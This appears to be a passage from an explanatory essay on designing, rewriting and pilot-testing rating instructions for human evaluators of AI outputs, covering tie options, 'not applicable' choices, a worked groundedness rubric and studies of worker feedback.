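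Weak preferences can be unstable, which is a further reason not to force them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot responses on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response again in 73.9 percent of the comparisons they had first rated "much better" and 58.6 percent of those they had rated "slightly better". The researchers used only the stronger preferences to test their models. There were 75 repeated comparisons, so the percentages imply counts of 34 of 46 and 17 of 29, and the difference could be chance. But 17 of 29 is close to half, as random choice would produce, and a form with only "A" and "B" would not have distinguished those answers from the firmer ones.

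Ties can also end up labeled as preferences in training data. According to *TODO* (2024), 17.0 percent of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large dataset scored by GPT-4, are ties. Ties still make up 12.1 percent of a version that developers use to train models, in which each pair is labeled with a winner and a loser. The labels on these ties are arbitrary, so a model trained on them learns to prefer one of two answers that the scorer rated equally good.

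The case against ties is that some raters overuse them. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of aesthetic quality, reports that one annotator never chose a tie while another did so in 25.7 percent of comparisons. Annotators who chose more ties agreed less with the consensus, and the paper suggests that excessive ties obscure genuine differences. That may be right, but a rater who chooses a tie when most others pick a winner disagrees with the consensus by definition, even if the tie is the better answer. Personal habits also affected scores. When the annotators rated one item at a time, the share of scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10 percent for one annotator to 81 percent for another.

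Stronger evidence that ties can hide real differences comes from LLM judges, not people. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored responses one at a time gave both responses the same score in 59.8 percent of pairs. When it compared them directly, it called only 3.9 percent of pairs ties. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were equal although the reference standard preferred one response. The direct comparison picked a winner in 97.9 percent of these and was right 78.5 percent of the time. Pushing a judge to choose can therefore bring out knowledge that a coarse scale loses. The unstable "slightly better" answers suggest that this doesn't always work for people.

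A five-option scale is a reasonable compromise because it lets raters express a slight preference. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on one of its models, describes human evaluations that used such a scale, with a tie as the middle option. Computing the results from the finer scale did not change the ranking of the models, but having the scale helped annotators feel confident in their answers.

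Teams then have to decide how to count the ties. Suppose model A gets 45 votes, model B gets 35 and 20 are ties. Dropping the ties gives A 45 of 80 votes, or 56 percent. Counting each tie as half a win, as Cohere does, gives A 55 percent. Counting every tie against A gives it 45 percent. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* tried all three methods and warns that dropping ties gives an optimistic estimate of how easily an evaluation can tell two models apart.

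A single tie button also covers several situations. Both answers may be excellent, both may be useless, or one may be brief and the other thorough, so that the better one depends on what the user wanted. A rater who reads "Tie: both responses are equally good" would probably not choose it for that last pair, so the instructions need to specify whether it counts as a tie. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) offered "both good" and "both bad" but counted both as ties, which works for comparing two models but doesn't help a company decide whether to release either. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has a separate option labelled "Both bad / cannot judge". This should be two options, because it mixes evidence that the models answered badly with evidence that the item can't be judged reliably.

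Cohere's form avoids most of this by having annotators score each answer from 1 to 5 before they compare them. A tie between two 5s then looks different from a tie between two 1s. This requires three judgements per comparison instead of one.

### "Not applicable" and short comments

Some criteria don't apply to every item, which leaves raters with no reasonable rating to give. Suppose raters score 100 answers from 1 to 5 for their citations, and 40 of the answers are poems. The 60 factual answers average 3.0. If the raters give every poem a 1 because it has no citations, the overall average is 2.2. If they give every poem a 5 because nothing is missing, the average is 3.8. If they can mark the poems "not applicable", the average covers only the 60 factual answers and stays at 3.0.

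A "not applicable" option is as easy to overuse as the separate "cannot judge" option, so it needs a rule, such as "Choose this if the user asked for fiction". It also affects totals. If four criteria are worth up to 5 points each, a poem with one inapplicable criterion can earn at most 15 points out of 20. Averaging the remaining three removes the penalty but gives each of them more weight than it has for items rated on all four.

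If the user's request alone settles whether a criterion applies, the person who prepares the items can mark in advance whether it does, so raters don't need a "not applicable" option that they might overuse.

A short comment can preserve information that checkboxes can't. For example, "Insulting, but the user asked for it" shows why the rater was unsure and how to fix the instructions. But at 20 seconds each, comments on 1,000 ratings would add about five and a half hours of rating time, and somebody has to read them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made its notes optional, which takes less time, but a blank note doesn't show that the rater had no doubts.

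Requiring a comment only when a rater chooses a tie, several options or "not applicable" discourages honest use of those options as much as lazy use, because a rater can avoid typing by giving a definite rating instead. Asking for a comment on a random tenth of the ratings, whatever the rater chose, takes about 33 minutes per 1,000 ratings and doesn't give raters a reason to hide their doubts.

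## Rewriting flawed instructions, with worked examples

Ruan and colleagues illustrate each kind of flaw with a faulty instruction and an improved version. Four of these pairs deal with missing knowledge or inflexible wording. They are teaching examples, and the paper doesn't report anyone rating items with both versions, so the best way to judge the rewrites is to try them on a few items.

### Adding what raters don't know

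In one faulty instruction, raters must evaluate how some code uses "object-oriented programming (OOP) principles", with no further help. Object-oriented programming organises code into objects, which combine data with the operations on that data. The rewrite lists four principles (encapsulation, inheritance, polymorphism and abstraction), defines each in a sentence or two, and links to a web page for raters who don't know them.

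This helps programmers, because two of them will now check the same four things. It helps people who can't program much less. The rewrite defines encapsulation as hiding an object's properties so that other code has to change them through the object's methods. A reader has to know what properties and methods are and find them in the code. The definition of "static" polymorphism could confuse even a programmer. It describes one object having "different forms of expression", but programmers normally use the term for things like several functions that share a name and take different inputs.

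The rewrite also makes the instruction more rigid, because raters now have to check for all four principles. A ten-line script that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius needs none of them. A rater who treats the list as a set of requirements will mark the script down and prefer a program that does the same calculation with three layers of unnecessary inheritance. The original wording was vague, but it left raters free to decide that the principles weren't needed.

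Extra wording could fix that: "Judge whether the code uses these principles where they would help. A short script may need none." But only a programmer can tell where they would help, so the project has to hire programmers, who need little more than the names of the four principles.

The other rewrite for missing knowledge adds a promise of training in Doccano, the annotation program, and a link to its website, but the instructions still don't explain how to use it. A general website can explain how the program works, but not how raters should enter a ranking of four summaries for this project. If a trainer explains that aloud, the next team to reuse the written instructions still won't have the explanation.

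This gap is much easier to close than the one about programming. A screenshot and two or three sentences on where to click would be enough, and they wouldn't restrict how evaluators judge a summary.

### Loosening what is too rigid

The rewritten website instructions keep the single score from 1 to 10 and cut the nine design aspects to "aesthetics, navigation and functionality", without defining these three terms.

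The old list was long, but it helped define the criteria. Colours, fonts and the balance of text and images show what "aesthetics" covers, and menus and buttons do the same for "navigation". Loading speed probably belongs under "functionality". Without the list, one rater may mark down a page that takes ten seconds to load, while another ignores the delay because they take "functionality" to mean only that the forms work. The only clear improvement is that the new version drops "adherence to modern design principles", which assumed that raters knew those principles.

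The shorter version is also flawed by Ruan and colleagues' own standards, because it doesn't explain what a 4 or a 7 means. They call this flaw Unclear Rating and illustrate how to fix it by expanding another website instruction from 6 words to 75. The rewrite explains the ends of the scale and suggests a 3 or 4 out of 5 for a generally good site with one major flaw. Raters can therefore score a beautiful site whose menu doesn't work. The longer text is also more flexible than the 6-word original, because the word "consider" leaves raters free to depart from the suggestion. A good repair of the nine-part instruction would borrow the sentence about a site with one major flaw and keep most of the nine aspects as examples under the three headings.

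In the original instructions of the last pair, raters add up scores for the sentences of a summary, which can't measure coherence. In the rewrite, they evaluate "the overall quality of each summary" and compare the summaries on the four criteria. This removes the faulty sum, but it's still somewhat unclear whether raters should produce one ranking or four.

It also abandons sentence-by-sentence checks for criteria that suit them. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, had six physicians rate 300 answers to patients' questions, two-thirds of them written by language models. Each physician rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time. Agreement is on Randolph's kappa, which works out chance agreement from the number of options alone:

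| Criterion | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |

When the physicians rated single sentences instead of whole answers, they agreed more about correctness but much less about relevance. That makes sense, since one sentence is often enough to show a factual error but rarely enough to show whether an answer meets the patient's needs. The gain on correctness may be smaller than it looks, because the physicians rated nearly every sentence correct and Randolph's kappa doesn't adjust for lopsided ratings. Rating sentences also took almost twice as long, about 460 seconds per answer instead of 239, though Bologna and colleagues found that rating three sentences per answer instead of six gave similar results.

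Ruan and colleagues' definitions of the four summary criteria show which ones evaluators can check sentence by sentence. Consistency is about whether the facts match the source, fluency is about individual sentences, coherence is about all the sentences together, and relevance is about whether the summary captures the key points. So the instruction could read: "For consistency and fluency, check each sentence. For relevance and coherence, judge the summary as a whole." This is a little longer than their rewrite, but it fits all four criteria.

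### How one repair causes the other flaw

Ruan and colleagues also offer ten principles for writing instructions. The principle on prior knowledge is to explain the subject, tools and ideas well enough for "non-expert annotators" to understand. The principle on simplicity and flexibility is to keep the text straightforward, avoid rigid requirements and leave "room for reasonable judgment". Another is to give guidance on a broad range of scenarios, including exceptional ones. Each is sensible, but they often conflict, and the paper gives no advice on what to do when that happens.

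The easiest explanation to write is a list of things to check, but raters can easily take such a list as a set of requirements, as with the four programming principles. Cutting a rigid list can also remove the only clue to what a criterion means, as with the website.

Flexible instructions also require raters to know more. Anyone can take off a point for each claim without a citation. If the writer replaces that rule with "check the claims that matter", the birthday poem no longer loses points for missing citations, but raters have to know which claims matter. A rater who has never heard of the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen won't know to check a claim about taking them together.

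Making a vague criterion more definite risks making it too rigid. *How to Write Data Labeling/Annotation Guidelines* (Ziyou Yan, 2023), a practitioner's guide, suggests replacing the question "Is this adult content?" with the more objective "Is this nudity?" Raters will probably agree more about nudity, but they will have to flag a Renaissance nude and pass a sexually explicit story. Yan accepts that some tasks should stay subjective, and notes that Google's instructions for search-result raters tell them to "use your judgment" 19 times.

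The two repairs don't always conflict. The Doccano screenshot gives raters knowledge without restricting their judgement, and deleting "modern design principles" makes the website instruction both simpler and less demanding. Before adding a sentence, a writer can ask whether it defines a word or dictates a score, because only the second kind can make the instructions more rigid. The writer can also check, before cutting a sentence, whether raters were relying on it as a definition.

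### An order of work

Writers can avoid much of the trouble by working in this order:

1. State the purpose of the ratings.
2. Define the terms.
3. Separate what applies to every item from what applies only to some.
4. Add examples, and an exit for items that don't fit.

The purpose comes first because it shows which rules are unnecessary, so the writer can cut them before defining their terms. It also helps raters with cases the writer didn't foresee. Definitions come before conditions because nobody can decide when a criterion applies without knowing what it means. Examples come late because a change to a rule can make an example wrong. Yan recommends a similar sequence: why the task matters, what it is, what the terms mean, how to decide, and then examples. Yan also suggests letting raters who can't do the task choose an "Unsure" label or release the item.

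Each concept should have one name throughout. The instructions that Ruan and colleagues wrote for their students define a flaw called "Inflexible Instructions", then call it "Lack of adaptability" in the procedure and the worked examples. The students could sort this out in a training session, but someone who had only the text would have to guess that the two names mean the same thing.

The full manual for the goal-displacement study by Ariel and Laban follows much the same order. It opens with the purpose and lists what raters are not scoring, such as grammar and politeness. It then defines the three measures, one of which applies only if the scenario lists a hard constraint. An answer that only advises "talk to your doctor" scores 1 for the goal, but if the user faces an emergency, an answer that sends them straight to hospital scores 3. Raters who are torn between non-adjacent scores,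 such as 0 and 2, flag the answer for discussion instead of guessing.

Even this careful manual has a rule that fits one scale better than another. Raters who hesitate between two neighbouring scores must choose the lower one, to prevent inflated scores. A low score is bad on the goal scale but good on the displacement scale, so the rule counts against a borderline answer on the first and in its favour on the second. The two outside recruits worked from material based on the manual, not from the full text, so their high agreement doesn't show how well the whole manual works. Ariel and Laban don't rely on their own agreement either, since people who develop a rubric together agree "almost by construction".

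### A worked example

The following example is invented. A company has an assistant that answers questions from a set of documents, and it gives raters this instruction:

> Rate groundedness from 1 to 5. Deduct a point for each missing element: introduction, conclusion, first source, second source.

The instruction has both faults. It doesn't explain "groundedness", and its deductions suit only one kind of answer. Three items show the effect:

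- **Capital city:** A user asks for the capital of Kenya. The assistant has a travel guide that names Nairobi, and it replies, "The capital of Kenya is Nairobi."
- **Poem:** A user asks for four lines about a lighthouse. The assistant has no documents and writes the poem.
- **Report:** A user supplies two council documents and asks for a report, with sources, on whether a new night bus is succeeding. The report has an introduction and a conclusion and cites both documents. It puts the rise in passengers at 40 percent, but the document it cites gives 14 percent.

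The correct answer about Nairobi lacks all four elements and scores 1. The poem also lacks them and scores 1, unless a generous rater counts its first and last lines as an introduction and a conclusion. The report scores 5, although its most important figure is wrong.

**Stating the purpose.** The writer adds a sentence at the top:

> We want to know whether users can trust the assistant to stick to the documents it has.

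An introduction and a conclusion have nothing to do with that, so the writer deletes both deductions. The deductions for sources seem relevant, so the writer keeps them. The answer about the capital city and the poem now score 3, and the report still scores 5.

**Defining the terms.** The writer next has to decide what groundedness means. Microsoft's *GroundednessEvaluator Class*, the documentation for a tool that scores AI answers, describes it as how far a response is grounded in the information supplied with the request. That leaves open what to do with a claim that is true but isn't in the documents. Ruan and colleagues settle the same point in a rewritten definition of factual consistency, which counts extra information in a summary as an inconsistency even if it is true. The company wants the same strictness:

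> Rate how grounded the answer is, from 1 to 5. A claim is grounded if the documents support it, whether or not the answer cites them. A true claim that is not in the documents is ungrounded.
>
> 5: The documents support every claim.
> 4: A detail is slightly off, but not enough to mislead the user.
> 3: The documents support most of the answer, but not a claim that matters to the user's question.
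> 2: The documents support only a small part of the answer.
> 1: The documents support none of it.

The scale resembles one in *GRAFT* (2026), where three annotators judged whether scientific papers supported the statements a system had extracted from them. There, 96.5 percent of the statements averaged 4 or more, so the study hardly tested the wording of the lower scores.

This definition makes the remaining deductions unnecessary, because an answer can be grounded without citing anything. The capital city answer now scores 5. The report scores 3, because the user wanted to know whether the bus was succeeding and the passenger figure is central to that question. The writer has supplied the missing knowledge, but the scale still doesn't fit the poem, which has become harder to score. One rater gives it 1 because no document supports it, and another gives it 5 because it makes no claims that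 need support.

**Separating what always applies from what sometimes applies.** The writer puts a check before the scale and a question after it:

> Before you rate, check that the assistant had documents and that the answer makes factual claims. If either is missing, choose "not applicable" and go to the next item.
>
> If the user asked for sources, also answer yes or no: does the answer show which document each main claim comes from?

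Under the rewritten rule, the poem is rated "not applicable", and the answer about the capital city keeps its 5. The report gets a 3 for groundedness and a "yes" for its sources, because it cites documents but doesn't agree with them. The original rule treated citing a document and agreeing with it as the same thing.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) used a similar check. Raters first saw an output without its source and decided whether they could understand it, and only then judged whether the source supported it. The study excluded outputs that were too hard to read and reported how many there were.

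*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested an assistant that answers students' questions about policy. A filter blocked four of the test questions before the assistant looked up any documents, so the researchers left groundedness undefined for those four. On the other 39, three raters reached an alpha of 0.894.

**Adding examples and an exit.** The last additions deal with the two points that raters are most likely to misunderstand, and with items they can't rate:

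> A user asks when a shop opens, and the only document is its price list. "It opens at 9" scores 1 even if that is true. Another user asks why a bridge closed and when it will reopen. An answer that explains the closure correctly but says the bridge will reopen in June instead of October scores 3. If you cannot open a document, choose "document missing". If you cannot tell whether it supports a claim, choose "cannot judge".

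The three scores stay the same, but the bridge example makes a rater less likely to treat the wrong passenger figure as a small slip and give the report a 4.

| Version | Capital city | Poem | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Purpose stated | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Terms defined | 5 | 1 or 5 | 3 |
| Conditions separated | 5 | not applicable | 3, sources: yes |
| Examples and exit added | 5 | not applicable | 3, sources: yes |

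Raters may overuse options such as "cannot judge", but they don't always. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people made about 23,000 judgements about how someone should act in various scenarios. They could mark a scenario "not applicable" if it contained errors, and hardly any did. But the scenarios probably contained few errors, so the result doesn't show how people would use a "cannot judge" option when faced with many difficult documents.

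The finished instruction has about 235 words, up from 19 in the original. Raters have to read all of it once, and extra text alone made no measurable difference in the experiment with surgical images. But most of the new words are definitions, conditions and examples, and a rater who gets a poem can stop after the first check.

The instruction still has weaknesses. An answer that makes only one claim can't really earn a 2 or a 3, because the documents either support the claim or they don't. A model that gives short answers will therefore get more 5s and 1s than one that writes reports. Raters may also disagree about which claims matter to the user. And if the travel guide had wrongly given Mombasa as the capital, the answer "Mombasa" would score 5, because the scale measures groundedness, not accuracy. If the company also cares about accuracy, it needs a second criterion and possibly different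 raters.

Working through three items exposed the worst problems without using any raters, but only a trial with readers who didn't write the new text can show how other people will read it.

### Why a declaration is weaker than a test

*Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models with advice on working with expert annotators, recommends checking instructions against each of the eight flaws instead of relying on the project lead to notice them. This is a good habit, but a writer can still go down the list and simply declare each flaw absent.

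*HelloBench* (Que, Duan and colleagues, 2024), which tests how well language models write long texts, came close to doing this. Five university students scored 2,588 answers, using a checklist of questions for each kind of task and then an overall score from 0 to 10. The paper explains in a sentence or two each how its instructions avoid seven of the flaws that Ruan and colleagues identified. It describes the instructions as "adaptable and flexible" and reports that annotators received the necessary background information.

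The published checklists seem inconsistent with that description. For open-ended questions, one item requires "no fewer than 500 words". That is understandable in a test of long writing, but the paper's sample question, about whether science can turn other metals into gold, asks only for an answer "long enough" to be comprehensive. An excellent answer of 450 words would miss a minimum that the prompt never mentioned. Another item tells annotators to treat an answer as factually incorrect if it contains even a minor error. Que and colleagues explain that they made each checklist item "as complex as possible" to help an LLM judge tell answers apart. This may have suited the judge, but Ruan and colleagues recommend simplicity.

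The strict wording also clashes with the scoring scale. Annotators scored each checklist item 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the instructions reserve 0.75 for answers that meet most of the requirements but have minor faults. Suppose a long answer about the history of chess gets one date wrong. Two annotators could both follow the instructions and still score its accuracy differently, because the scale calls for 0.75 while the checklist requires them to treat the answer as incorrect, which probably means a 0.

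The declaration about prior knowledge is no easier to confirm. One checklist item is whether scientific terms and phenomena are "completely factually accurate and up-to-date", and the questions cover science, health and technology. Judging whether a nuclear reaction can produce gold, for example, requires some knowledge of physics. Que and colleagues mention the students' English certificates but no scientific training. The printed instructions contain no background on any subject, though the students may have received some separately.

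Correlations between pairs of students ranged from 0.47 to 0.89, which Que and colleagues describe as relatively high. Most of the low figures involve one student, whose correlations with the other four were between 0.47 and 0.69. The other four correlated with one another at 0.66 or more. This student may have been careless, read the instructions differently, or been the only one to check the facts. The correlations don't show which explanation is right, so they neither support nor refute the declaration.

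Que and colleagues deserve credit for printing their instructions in full, because otherwise nobody could check the declaration. The declaration is weak evidence because the people who wrote the instructions also judged them, and writers have trouble noticing what they have left out. It also doesn't mention any item on which the instructions might have failed. A more useful statement would name one such item for each flaw and give the result. For inflexibility, it could give the score that two annotators gave to a sound 450-word answer.

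## Testing instructions on people before use

Writers tend to miss what they have left out, so other people have to test their instructions. It makes sense to start with the cheapest test, because paying forty raters to find a broken link wastes money.

### Five checks in order of cost

The easiest check is a cold read. Someone outside the team reads the instructions, rates a few items, and marks every place where they had to stop or guess. The writer stays silent, because anything the writer has to explain aloud is missing from the text. A cold read can reveal undefined terms, missing steps and contradictions in about half an hour, but it is much less likely to reveal problems with a word like "grounded", which readers can misunderstand without noticing.

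The reader should rate something, because instructions often look fine until someone uses them. Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, had 167 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge screenshots of 135 tasks from the site. On a five-point scale, the tasks averaged 4.25 for vocabulary and 3.99 for how clearly they specified the data wanted. This surprised the researchers, who had heard widespread complaints about badly designed tasks. They suggest that the workers may have missed problems that appear only when someone does the task. They also suggest that people who write poor instructions may get poor results and leave the site.

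The next check is borrowed from survey research, where interviewers ask a few people how they understand a question before putting it to thousands. In a paraphrase interview, a reader explains in their own words what a criterion asks them to judge. In a think-aloud interview, the reader says what they are thinking while rating an item. If someone reads "rate how grounded the answer is" and says, "So I need to find out if it's true," the interviewer has found a misreading that may not show up in agreement scores, because two raters who share it could still have a perfect kappa.

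These interviews need items that people would judge differently depending on which of the likely readings they adopt. For "grounded", one such item is an answer with a true but unsupported claim. Five 45-minute interviews take nearly four hours. They probably miss some careless reading, since people tend to be more careful when someone is listening.

A comprehension quiz takes an hour or two to write, but it can test every rater, not just a sample. In *Sprout*, Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2018) describe a version in which workers complete a tutorial with feedback and then must pass a set of questions before they start. They distinguish this from the common attention check, which shows whether workers are reading but not whether they understand.

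Short quizzes are easy to pass by luck. Someone who guesses on five yes/no questions has a 19 percent chance of getting at least four right. With ten questions and the same 80 percent pass mark, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

A team that gives raters a quiz also assumes that its own answers are correct. If the answer key gives a birthday poem 1 out of 5 because it has no citations, the team trains raters to follow a bad rule and rejects those who object. When most newcomers miss the same question, the team should reread the instructions before replacing them.

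A pilot is a small trial of the whole procedure. If six people each rate 40 items at two minutes per item, the pilot takes eight hours of work in total. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend including as many difficult and borderline items as possible, because changing a rule later can mean redoing work. They suggest that experts or project managers try the task first, followed by the kind of people who will do the real work, until no questions remain. They warn that stopping after the experts is risky because experts may use implicit knowledge that other annotators don't have.

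Klie and colleagues found that papers introducing text datasets rarely mention pilot studies. *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing* (2023) reviewed how researchers who use online workers describe their pilots. Only 14 papers, or 8.2 percent, mentioned using a pilot to improve the instructions. Others may have done so without reporting it since, according to the review, authors often mention experimenting repeatedly with a task's design but give no details.

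The most expensive check is to have a second team rate items using only the written instructions, with no training session and nobody to ask. This tests most directly whether the instructions contain everything raters need, and the credit-claiming codebook requires it.

A second team can also show whether a study's conclusions depend on who did the rating. Ariel and Laban recalculated some of their results using the scores from their two outside recruits. Ranking nine models by their rates of goal displacement gave nearly the same order with the recruits' scores as with the authors' own (rank correlation 0.94). The rates themselves differed more. For small open models, the rate was 33.3 percent using the recruits' scores and 42.9 percent using the authors', although with a sample of 96 answers, that gap could be due to chance.

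### How many readers a check needs

If a problem affects a share p of readers, each reader has a chance of 1 − p of not meeting it. The chance that none of n readers meets it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of readers affected | 3 readers | 5 readers | 10 readers | 20 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
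| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen popularised this reasoning in 2000 when he advised that five test users are enough. Five is a reasonable number for finding a problem that trips up three readers in ten. If a problem affects only one reader in ten, five users are more likely to miss it than find it, and a team needs 22 for a 90 percent chance of finding it.

The formula assumes that the readers are independent of one another and resemble the future raters. Colleagues who know the project's unwritten rules don't resemble those raters, so p can be zero for them even if it is high for everyone else.

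The calculation also treats a problem as found as soon as a reader meets it, but someone has to notice it. If half of the affected readers misunderstand a word without showing it, a problem that affects 30 percent of readers is visible in only 15 percent. The chance of finding it with five readers then falls from 83 to 56 percent. Interviews help because the interviewer can notice misunderstandings that the reader doesn't.

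Using an average for p overestimates the share of problems that readers will find. Suppose half the problems in a text each affect 50 percent of readers and the other half each affect 10 percent. Using the average of 30 percent gives an estimate that five readers will find about 83 percent of the problems. They would actually find about 97 percent of the common problems and 41 percent of the rare ones, or 69 percent overall.

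To reveal over-rigid wording, a test must also include an item that the rule doesn't fit. If a rule doesn't fit poems and 5 percent of a chatbot's answers are poems, a random sample of 20 answers has a 64 percent chance of including one, whereas adding a poem on purpose guarantees it.

A team with ten test readers should usually give the first draft of the instructions to five of them and the revised draft to the other five. Revisions often introduce new problems, and the readers can't find these if all ten see only the first draft.

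### How a pilot separates the two flaws

Low agreement can have several causes, so *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends analysing the patterns of disagreement. For this analysis, a pilot needs several kinds of item, at least two raters who know the subject, and a form that records more than the rating.

In this invented pilot, four lay raters and two specialists decide whether chatbot answers are acceptable. The instructions tell them to reject any answer that makes a claim without a source. They rate ten answers of each kind, note whether they looked anything up, and can tick "no option fits" beside their rating.

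| Kind of answer | Lay raters agree with each other | Specialists agree with each other | Lay raters agree with specialists | Lookups in 40 lay ratings | "No option fits" in 60 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts | 90% | 90% | 93% | 2 | 0 |
| Medicines | 85% | 90% | 55% | 17 | 2 |
| Poems | 53% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 23 |
| Personal dilemmas | 60% | 60% | 65% | 1 | 3 |

The lay raters seem to lack the knowledge they need to rate the answers about medicines. They agree with one another on these answers almost as often as on everyday facts, so the problem only shows when someone compares their ratings with the specialists'. The 17 lookups suggest that some lay raters knew they lacked this knowledge. The team still has to find out whether a sentence of explanation would be enough or whether specialists should rate these answers.

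The ratings of poems suggest that the rule requiring sources is too rigid. Specialists do no better than lay raters, so more knowledge wouldn't help, and more than a third of the ratings include a complaint that no option fits. Presumably some raters have rejected poems for lacking sources while others have ignored the rule. Exempting fiction would probably settle most of these cases.

The dilemmas are harder to interpret. Raters in both groups disagree, but few look things up or complain about the options. They may have different values, or "acceptable" may be so vague that each rater has given it their own meaning. A few paraphrase interviews would help distinguish these explanations. If raters describe the criterion in the same way and still disagree, their values probably differ, and the team should not try to remove the disagreement.

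The lay raters agree 72 percent of the time, averaged over all 40 items. A team that saw only this figure might give everyone more training, but the only effect on the poems would be that raters learned to reject them consistently.

With ten items of each kind, a 10-point difference between the specialists' figures amounts to one answer, so only large gaps mean much. Lay raters and specialists can also differ because the specialists follow a professional convention that the project doesn't want. Before treating the specialists as right, someone should ask them to explain a few of the disputed ratings.

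The table would also miss a rigid rule that everyone obeys without complaint. To catch such rules, the form can ask after each rating, "Would you have given the same rating without these instructions?" Many "no" answers on one kind of item show that the rule and the raters' judgement differ there. The raters aren't necessarily right, but the writer should look at those items.

### Experiments with worker feedback

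Several experiments have tested whether feedback from workers improves instructions. They used small online jobs such as labelling pictures or looking up facts, not ratings of AI outputs.

*Prototype Tasks* (Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues, 2017) provides the most direct comparison of task designs before and after testing. Seven requesters, people with experience of posting jobs online, each wrote instructions for three tasks: deciding whether websites supported legalising marijuana, finding answers on web pages, and summarising a video. A few workers tried each task and commented on it, and the requesters then revised their designs. The researchers randomly assigned new workers to the original or revised version. The requesters compared the two sets of results without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version's results 51 times and the original's 31 times.

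The revised version won 62 percent of the comparisons, a useful but modest advantage. Gaikwad and colleagues treat a significant result with only seven requesters as an indirect sign of a large effect, but the test used 82 comparisons as if they were independent, when they all came from the same seven people. The experiment also had no group that revised without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from writing a second draft or from seeing the first workers' results.

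The comments show that workers notice both flaws. One asked for more detail about the format and length of the summary. Another "had to skip one that had no possible content" to answer the question, and wanted the instructions to cover such cases. But 49 percent of the feedback concerned the interface and accessibility, so a team that asks only about the wording will miss much of what workers notice.

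Bragg and colleagues collected more structured feedback with their tool, Sprout. Workers decided whether an item could have more than one correct answer under the current instructions. They wrote a rule to settle the answer if it could, and a test question with an explanation otherwise. The tool grouped the confusing items for the requester. For the question "Is this an image of a car?", these included a picture of cars on a ferry.

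Eleven students acted as requesters. They had 18 minutes to improve the instructions for each of two tasks, using Sprout for one and sorting the items themselves, without worker feedback, for the other. Two experts rated the instructions from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. For the car task, one expert's ratings averaged 4.0 with Sprout and 2.8 without, and the other's averaged 3.2 and 2.0. With so few requesters, these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.11). For the second task, recognising travel websites, neither expert found any difference.

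The experts based their ratings on how many kinds of ambiguous item the instructions covered, so a text with more rules could score higher even if workers couldn't follow them. Bragg and colleagues would have preferred to measure the accuracy of workers who used the instructions, but each requester had a different idea of what counted as a car, so there were no shared correct answers.

Workers are better at noticing ambiguities in instructions than at guessing what the requester meant. In *WingIt* (Manam and Quinn, 2018), 304 workers did web searches using 34 sets of instructions that contained 65 deliberate ambiguities. One task was to find out when "the Harry Potter movie" came out, without being told which film. Some workers had no way to ask for clarification. Others could post a question with their best guess at the answer, or edit the instructions directly. They then either continued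 with their guess or waited up to three minutes for the requester to confirm or correct it.

| What workers could do | Correct results |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% |
| Ask and carry on with a guess | 41% |
| Edit and carry on with a guess | 40% |
| Ask and wait for the requester | 63% |
| Edit and wait for the requester | 64% |

Guessing barely helped, because a wrong guess became part of the instructions for later workers. When the task was to find the price of an iPhone, workers in the United States answered in dollars and workers in India in rupees. Both choices were sensible, but only the requester knew which currency the project needed. The researchers played the requesters and had planted the ambiguities themselves, so they could answer quickly and confidently. On a real project, a worker may ask the lead about something the team never decided.

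This is a good reason to keep taking questions after the pilot, provided someone adds the answers to the instructions. It also shows that asking has limits, since more than a third of the results were wrong even when the requester replied, and no group of workers correctly guessed the requester's meaning for more than 25 of the 65 ambiguities.

It is harder to say which changes to the text matter most. Wu and Quinn wrote one version of a task that ignored seven common pieces of advice, such as to use bullet points and give examples, and seven more versions that each followed only one of them. Fifteen workers did each version. None of the seven produced significantly more accurate answers than the original, though some differed from one another. Accuracy was 50 percentage points higher with the version that named the tools to use than with the version that let workers answer each question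 separately.

With 15 workers per version, even a 30-point gain over the original was not statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed useful improvements. Fixing one of the text's seven faults may also achieve little if the other six still confuse people. The share of viewers who took the job was 45 points lower for the version that explained how the requester would accept or reject work than for the original. The drop might be due to the mention of rejection or to the length, since that version had 199 words and the others averaged about 91. A team that recruits online should check how many people leave after reading the instructions, because those who stay may not be typical.

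### Repeated refinement

The largest reported gains come from revising instructions several times, but the evidence concerns language models. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) describes SILICON, a method for labelling business and social media texts with a model. In the paper's October 2025 version, repeatedly refined guidelines raised agreement between model and human labels by 0.1 to 0.5 kappa over guidelines written in one go. The comparison covers six tasks, including detecting toxic language and working out from support conversations what customers want.

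A gain of 0.5 would turn near-chance agreement into moderate agreement, so the first drafts for some of these tasks must have left out a great deal. But higher agreement with human labels doesn't always mean better instructions. If the people who supply the labels also refine the instructions, part of the gain may come from writing down their own habits, which is harmful if those habits are mistakes rather than sound conventions.

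The improved text may not suit human raters either. Cheng and colleagues argue that people benefit from concise guidelines, which hold their attention, while models do best with exhaustive ones that anticipate unusual cases. Because a model doesn't skim or get bored, several rounds of refinement on one could produce a text that raters don't want to finish. If the final version is meant for human raters, the team needs to test it on people.

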